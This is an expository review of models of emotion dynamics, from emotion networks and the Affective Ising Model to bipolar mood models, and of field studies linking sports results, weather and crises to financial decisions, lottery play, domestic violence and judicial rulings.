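A grade can make a student ashamed first and irritable later. To represent this, researchers give each emotion its own equation and let it depend on the previous level of the others. For sadness and cheerfulness, both measured as distances from their usual levels, an invented example is

sadness(t) = 0.6·sadness(t−1) − 0.2·cheerfulness(t−1)

cheerfulness(t) = 0.5·cheerfulness(t−1) − 0.3·sadness(t−1)

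Suppose an event raises sadness by 10 and does not touch cheerfulness.

| Reports after the event | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 10 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheerfulness | 0 | −3 | −3.3 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Sadness without any link | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Cheerfulness reaches its lowest point two reports after an event that did not affect it directly, and the drop in cheerfulness then prolongs sadness. A single integrator cannot produce this delayed dip. Researchers often draw these systems as networks, with emotions as points connected by arrows. They have found that positive emotions cluster together, as do negative ones.

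The arrows don't show that one emotion causes another. If a worrying phone call makes someone anxious at once and sad an hour later, the network will contain an arrow from anxiety to sadness even if reducing the anxiety would not have reduced the sadness. Such models also need a lot of data. A model of eight emotions has 108 numbers to estimate (64 for the links, 8 constants and 36 for how the noise varies), while a week of ten beeps a day supplies at most 70 reports on each emotion.

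### Jumps between two stable states

In the baseline-return model and in stable versions of these networks, every upset eventually fades, however severe. But some people seem to move between a good state and a bad one, staying in each for a while. Loossens and colleagues built the Affective Ising Model to allow for this pattern. Physicists use Ising models to describe magnets, in which many tiny units influence their neighbours. In the Affective Ising Model, the units are on-off switches in two pools, one for positive and one for negative feeling. Switches in the same pool turn one another on, and switches in different pools turn one another off. The share of switches that are on in each pool, y1 or y2, is the strength of that feeling. The switches do not correspond to actual neurons.

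Each combination of positive and negative feeling has a value F, which works like height in a landscape:

F = Σ [ −Λi·yi² + Θi·yi + Ni·( yi·ln yi + (1 − yi)·ln(1 − yi) ) ] + Λ12·y1·y2

Λi is how strongly the switches in pool i excite one another, Θi is how hard they are to turn on, Ni is the size of the pool, and Λ12 is how strongly the pools inhibit each other. Feelings drift toward states with lower F, and random pushes sometimes move them to states with higher F. Over a long period, the person spends time in each state in proportion to exp(−F).

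The positive pool alone shows how a second stable state appears. Suppose N is 10 and Λ and Θ are equal, which makes the landscape symmetrical. When both are 15, there is one valley, at 0.5, which acts as a home base. When both are 30, there are two valleys, at 0.07 and 0.93, with a ridge between them at 0.5. If bad news takes a man from the upper valley down to 0.6, he hasn't crossed the ridge and tends to drift back up. If worse news takes him to 0.4, he has crossed it, so he slides down to 0.07 and usually stays there until something pushes him back over. DynAffect predicts a full recovery in both cases.

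Loossens and colleagues fitted the model to three separate weeks of diaries from about 200 first-year students and one week from 118 other adults, most of whom had depression, borderline personality disorder or both. The model predicted reports left out of the fitting better than the baseline-return model did in 63% of the 685 diaries. In about 35% of the diaries, the fitted model had more than one valley.

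But the second valley may come from the person's circumstances. Someone who feels tense in the office and relaxed at home will produce two clusters of ratings even if she has only one baseline at any given moment, and the fits did not include events because the diaries held hardly any information about them. The rating scale may also contribute. *Multimodality and skewness in emotion time series*, a reanalysis of seven diary studies with 835 people, found that multiple clusters were common but more likely when people answered with a slider, as Loossens and colleagues' participants did, than when they chose from a few fixed options. Loossens and colleagues recommend experiments with known events. The most informative one would give the same person small and large upsets and check whether she recovers only from the small ones.

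### How many state variables does bipolar mood need?

The diary models differ in how many quantities they track. *The Dynamics of Mood in Bipolar Disorder* covers models with one or two mood variables, models that add irritability as a third, and models with one variable for each symptom. Eldar and Niv's learning loop needs a variable for expectations as well as mood. Some of these differences lead to different predictions, but others matter little. For example, a modeller can turn valence and arousal into positive and negative affect by rotating the axes.

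Researchers disagree about whether mood varies along a continuum or switches between distinct states. A model fitted to quarterly ratings of more than 3,900 patients had three states (well, depressed and mixed) and nine probabilities of staying in a state or moving to another. Such a model makes the same predictions for a person who has been depressed for a month as for one who became depressed yesterday. If the length of an episode affects what happens next, the model needs another state variable to record it.

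A mood rating may combine a slow shift that lasts for days with an erratic short-term fluctuation. In 2022 Erdem Pulcu and colleagues separated the two and found that bipolar patients had unusually large slow shifts, while borderline patients had unusually large short-term fluctuations. The average and variance of the ratings missed this difference. By those measures, people with bipolar disorder fall between healthy people and people with borderline personality disorder, as if they had a milder form of the latter. The order of the ratings distinguished the diagnoses but did not predict how unwell a person was.

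Researchers also disagree about whether patients have one home base or several. *Testing frameworks for personalizing bipolar disorder* could not rule out a single cluster in patients' symptom scores. A model with one stable point generated manic scores that did not differ significantly from the real ones (p = 0.29), but its depressive scores did (p = 0.003). The kind of baseline-return model used in DynAffect fitted both sets of scores much worse.

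Models can be compared by how well they forecast mood, and so far simple ones have mostly done best. In a study of 84 patients, the best model used the previous four days of ratings and explained about half of the variation in the next day's mood. Forecasts seven days ahead were little better than predicting the person's average, as one would expect if mood returns to baseline within days. Some of the best predictions of episodes use no mood ratings. In one study that used wearable devices, the timing of a person's body clock was the most useful of 36 measures for predicting an episode the next day, with an early clock linked to mania and a late one to depression. The most important state variable for these patients may therefore be something other than a feeling.

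### Why diaries rarely include decisions

A diary prompt has to be short. In Loossens and colleagues' study, patients answered 27 questions in about two minutes, ten times a day. To fit a response equation, the researchers would also need to know what options a person had, what she thought each would lead to, and how she felt when she chose. Important decisions seldom coincide with a prompt, and most people make none in a given week. Researchers could add a standard choice to every prompt, such as a small gamble, but after twenty prompts many people would probably be repeating their earlier answers.

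A baseline-return model can estimate how a person felt at the time of a decision. If the woman whose project was cancelled signs a contract at eleven, two hours after the news, the model estimates her feeling then as 45, even if her phone last beeped at nine. The estimate is uncertain because anything may have happened in between, and it doesn't show whether the feeling affected her decision to sign.

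Decisions also affect diary ratings, even though the diaries don't record them. Suppose a gloomy man turns down a dinner invitation, spends the evening alone and is still gloomy at the day's last prompt. A model fitted to his ratings will estimate a weak pull towards his baseline. But part of his slow recovery comes from his choice to stay home, which his mood may have caused.

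## Field data on emotional events and real decisions

Diary studies record how people feel but rarely what they decide, while stock exchanges, lottery operators and police forces have records of millions of dated decisions but not of anyone's feelings. To link feelings to decisions, researchers use events that should change many people's moods without changing the merits of what they are deciding. For instance, a football result is no reason to sell shares in a bank, so if people sell after a defeat, the defeat may have affected their mood.

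Field data capture decisions with real stakes, in samples large enough to detect very small effects. But a football match also changes how much people drink, whom they spend the evening with and what they pay attention to, and any of these could alter their behaviour without a change in mood.

### Share prices after a defeat

Edmans, García and Norli (2007), in *Sports Sentiment and Stock Returns*, found that when a country lost in the elimination stage of the football World Cup, its stock market's return the next day was 0.49 percentage points lower than usual. The fall was larger after more important matches and for the shares of small companies. Markets also fell after losses in international cricket, rugby and basketball.

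Wins did not raise prices in the same way. This may be because a knockout win only takes a team to another match, whereas a loss eliminates it. Overconfidence among fans could also explain it. If both sides' supporters give their own team a 70% chance in an even match, a win produces a prediction error of +0.3 and a loss produces one of −0.7.

Mood is a more plausible explanation than lost sales for a half-per-cent fall in the whole stock market after the national team is knocked out. Brewers and broadcasters do lose some sales, but these losses could hardly justify a fall of that size. Prices cannot show how mood has this effect. Gloomy investors might expect lower profits, or they might expect the same profits and be less willing to bear the risk.

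### Lottery tickets after a surprise

Otto, Fleming and Glimcher (2016), in *Unexpected but Incidental Positive Outcomes Predict Real-World Gambling*, tested whether New Yorkers gamble more after good surprises. For each of the city's professional sports teams, they kept a running estimate p of its chance of winning:

PE = outcome − p

p(next) = p + 0.1·PE

The outcome is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. If a team with p at 0.8 loses, the prediction error is −0.8 and p drops to 0.72. If it then wins, the error is +0.28. The researchers added up each day's errors for all the local teams that played and compared the total with lottery sales the next day. They did the same with satellite measurements of sunshine, but compared those with sales on the same day.

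New Yorkers spend more than $1.3 billion a year on daily lottery games with fixed odds and prizes. A ticket's expected value is the same every day, so changes in sales must come from changes in buyers' behavior. The researchers explored 2011 sales data to choose an analysis, then ran it on 2012 data. They controlled for weekdays, months, holidays, paydays and storms.

A sports surprise one standard deviation above average raised sales by about 0.3%, and an equally unusual amount of sunshine raised them by about 0.35%. The largest surprises changed sales by up to 0.5%. Otto, Fleming and Glimcher estimated the extra spending after several unexpected wins at about $160,000, but this does not fit their other figures, since 0.5% of average daily sales of about $3.6 million is $18,000, or 0.3 cents per adult.

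Teams and weather in other cities did not have this effect on New Yorkers. The prediction errors, which measure departures from recent experience, predicted sales better than the number of wins or the amount of sunshine did. Rich and poor neighbourhoods responded almost identically.

Otto, Fleming and Glimcher concede that mood may not be needed to explain the result. Surprises could raise dopamine, which affects risk taking, without changing how anyone feels. Or people who have just seen one unlikely event may find another more believable. The weather effect could also arise because the first sunny day after a grey week brings people outdoors and past shops that sell lottery tickets.

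The delay in the sports result is also puzzling, because a win in the laboratory gambling game affects mood for only a minute or so. But fans read and talk about a big game the next day, and each reminder may renew the feeling. A state equation for such events would need to include the reminders as inputs.

### A city's mood in its tweets

Otto and Eichstaedt (2018), in *Real-world unexpected outcomes predict city-level mood states and risk-taking behavior*, tried to measure mood itself. They trained a program on 2,895 Facebook posts that people had rated for pleasantness. On posts outside the training set, its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ratings. They then used the program to score 5.2 million public tweets from six American metropolitan areas and averaged the scores for each county and day.

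In the 2013 data, which the researchers had kept for their final tests, tweets were slightly more positive on the day after local teams did better than expected. They were also more positive on unexpectedly sunny days, except in Los Angeles, where sunshine varies least. When tweets were more positive, people in New York and Chicago bought more lottery tickets. In the more responsive Chicago neighbourhoods, people spent an extra 1.9 cents per person on days when mood was two standard deviations above average.

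In Chicago, mood accounted for an estimated 7% of the link between sports surprises and gambling, and 18% of the link between sunshine surprises and gambling. In New York, it accounted for a significant part of the link for sport but not for sunshine.

Most of the link therefore remains unexplained, but this doesn't mean that mood matters little. Twitter users are younger and better educated than lottery players, so the tweets measure the gamblers' mood badly, which lowers the estimate. Other errors could raise it. For example, a tweet celebrating last night's game gets a high score because of its subject, even if its writer is in an ordinary mood.

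### Violence at home after an upset loss

In *Family Violence and Football*, Card and Dahl (2010) matched reports from 763 American police agencies of men's violence against their wives and girlfriends at home to 866 Sunday games played by six professional football teams between 1995 and 2006. They used the betting market's point spread, the margin by which bettors expect a team to win, to estimate what fans could reasonably have expected. Among games with the same spread, the winner is close to random, so any difference in violence between wins and losses should come from the result.

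Card and Dahl define an upset loss as a defeat when the betting market expected the home team to win by 4 points or more. Reports of violence rose by about 10% after such losses. After losses in games expected to be close, the rise was at most a third as large and not statistically significant. Unexpected wins did not reduce violence.

These agencies recorded 0.85 such reports per 100,000 people between noon and midnight on an ordinary football Sunday, so a 10% rise is about one extra report for every 1.2 million people. The rise on the Fourth of July is about three times as large.

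In Card and Dahl's model, an argument may turn violent when a man loses control, and the probability of this depends on the game:

after a loss: h0 + α·p

after a win: h0 − β·(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the team would win, and h0 is the chance of losing control after a result that was certain in advance. The constants α and β set the effects of bad and good news. If β is zero, which would fit the finding that wins had no protective effect, a loss by a team with a 70% chance of winning should have 1.4 times the effect of a loss by a team with a 50% chance. In the data, upset losses had three to four times the effect of close ones. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that large disappointments have disproportionately large effects, as large regrets do in regret theory.

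The effect also depended on how much the game mattered.

| Type of game | Rise in violence after an upset loss |
|---|---|
| Against a traditional rival | 20% |
| Against any other team | 8% |
| Home team could still reach the playoffs | 13% |
| Unusually many sacks, turnovers or penalties | 15% |
| Few sacks, turnovers and penalties | 7% |

Police record the hour of each incident, which gives a rare field estimate of how long an emotion's effect lasts. For games that started at 1 p.m., violence after upset losses rose between 3 and 6 p.m., when the games ended. For 4 p.m. games, it rose by 31% between 6 and 9 p.m. Neither group showed a significant rise in the following three hours. The effect seems to disappear within a few hours, although only 16 of the later games were upset losses.

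Fans did not seem to revise their expectations during the game. Suppose a team with a 70% chance of winning plays badly, and by half-time its chance is 40%. A fan who updates his expectations has a prediction error of −0.3 at half-time and another of −0.4 if the team loses. Card and Dahl found that violence depended on the odds before the game, and that adding the half-time score did not improve the prediction. It was as if fans experienced the whole error of −0.7 at the end. Models in which expectations adjust after every event would have trouble explaining this.

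### Drink and lost bets

Drinking, rather than disappointment, might explain the violence. Officers noted alcohol or drugs in about 20% of Card and Dahl's incidents, and those incidents did not rise significantly more than the others. But an officer's yes-or-no note is a crude measure. Violence was also slightly higher when teams unexpectedly beat traditional rivals, which drinking explains more easily than disappointment does.

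*Football, alcohol and domestic abuse* (Ivandić, Kirchmaier and Torres-Blas, 2021) had better data on alcohol, from eight years of domestic abuse calls in Greater Manchester. Abuse fell by 5% during the two hours of a match involving Manchester City or Manchester United, probably because the men were busy watching, then rose and peaked about ten hours after the match. All of the increase came from perpetrators who had been drinking. Results that went against the betting odds had no significant effect on abuse.

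A peak after ten hours is too late for a feeling that loses its influence within three, but it fits an afternoon match followed by an evening of drinking in the pub. The Manchester study compares match days with other days, while the American study compares losses with wins, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Men may also drink more because their team lost. Alcohol would then be one way the disappointment acts, and controlling for it would lead a researcher to underestimate the effect of the loss.

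Arnesen and Matsuzawa (2025), in *Sports Betting Legalization Amplifies Emotional Cues & Intimate Partner Violence*, extended Card and Dahl's analysis to crime data from 2011 to 2022, when many American states legalised sports betting. In the 2024 version, they estimate that legal betting increases the effect of an upset loss on violence by 10 percentage points. The increase was larger in states that allowed betting by phone, in places where people bet more, around paydays and for teams on a winning streak.

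The effect of winning streaks fits a prediction-error account, since fans of a team that keeps winning expect it to win again. But a lost bet affects more than a fan's feelings, because he is poorer and may have to explain this to his partner. The researchers interpret the pattern as financial loss amplifying an emotional reaction, but losing money could also start arguments by itself.

### Warm days in the immigration court

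Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, analysed 207,000 decisions by American immigration judges from 2000 to 2004. They found that judges made 6.55% fewer decisions in the applicant's favour when the day was 10°F warmer, even though the courtrooms had climate control. They linked this to earlier findings that temperature affects mood and appetite for risk.

The legal scholar Holger Spamann showed in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"* (2022) that coding and data errors had inflated the result. Correcting them cut the estimate by two thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. When he extended the sample to 1990–2019, warmer days were associated with slightly more favourable decisions, and the data ruled out an effect as large as the original estimate. Spamann also found no effect of temperature on the sentences that federal judges gave in criminal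 cases from 1992 to 2003.

Heyes and Saberian (2022), in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions" and Reply to Spamann*, acknowledged errors but reported that their main estimates remained significant and similar in size after correction. Those estimates cover only 2000–2004 and exclude Chinese applicants, and nobody has proposed a reason why heat would sway judges in those cases but not in a larger set. The 2019 paper also reported that warm weather reduced parole grants in California in 2012–15, but that pattern does not hold in 2016–19. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, reviewed the dispute for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and sided with Spamann.

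All the cases that a city's court decides on one day share the same temperature, so the sample of 207,000 cases contains far fewer independent comparisons, and chance can still matter. Analysts also have many reasonable choices about which years, applicants and controls to include, and some combination may produce an effect by luck. The lottery researchers limited this risk by fixing their main analysis before they ran it on the second year's sales.

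### The same people over time

All the studies described so far infer emotions from events that affect a whole city or country. Other researchers follow individuals and ask them about their attitudes to risk. In *Time varying risk aversion*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2018) surveyed clients of an Italian bank before and after the 2008 financial crisis and also had records of their investments. The clients were substantially more averse to risk after the crisis, and those whose aversion had risen sold more of their shares.

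A person might become more cautious because she has less money, expects to earn less, thinks a crash is more likely, or is frightened. The data did not fit the first two explanations. That leaves fear and the belief that a crash is more likely, which are hard to separate because fear may work partly by making bad outcomes come to mind more easily.

Guiso and colleagues included a laboratory experiment in the 2013 version of the paper to show that fear could have this effect. People who had watched a horror film were willing to give up a gamble for 27% less money than people who had not. But the 7,000-person experiment with film clips found no such effect, and the result from finance professionals did not replicate with students. The surveys show that people became more cautious after the crisis, but the evidence that fear was the reason is weaker.

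*Emotions and Risk Attitudes* (Meier, 2022) uses a large German survey that questions the same people repeatedly and, unlike most field research, includes their own reports of their feelings. Meier compared each person's answers at different times, so lasting differences between anxious and calm people could not produce the result. Changes in happiness, anger and fear were all associated with changes in a person's attitude to risk. Meier reported the same for patience in an earlier working paper, but the published article covers only risk.

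People report both their feelings and their risk attitudes in the survey, so their mood during the interview could affect both answers. Meier therefore also looked at people whose parent or child had died, an event that changes emotions for reasons unrelated to the survey. Their risk attitudes changed in a way that supports a large role for emotion. But a death in the family can also bring an inheritance, new duties or a different view of how long one will live, any of which is a reason to take more or less risk.

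In *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, Goossens (2022) had 2,266 people make choices about risk and delay every day during part of 2020. Their risk aversion and patience shifted from day to day with the change in the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital, but looked stable when whole survey waves were compared. The daily hospital figures probably frightened people, but also gave them information about their health and jobs, so some of the shift may have been a sensible response to the news.
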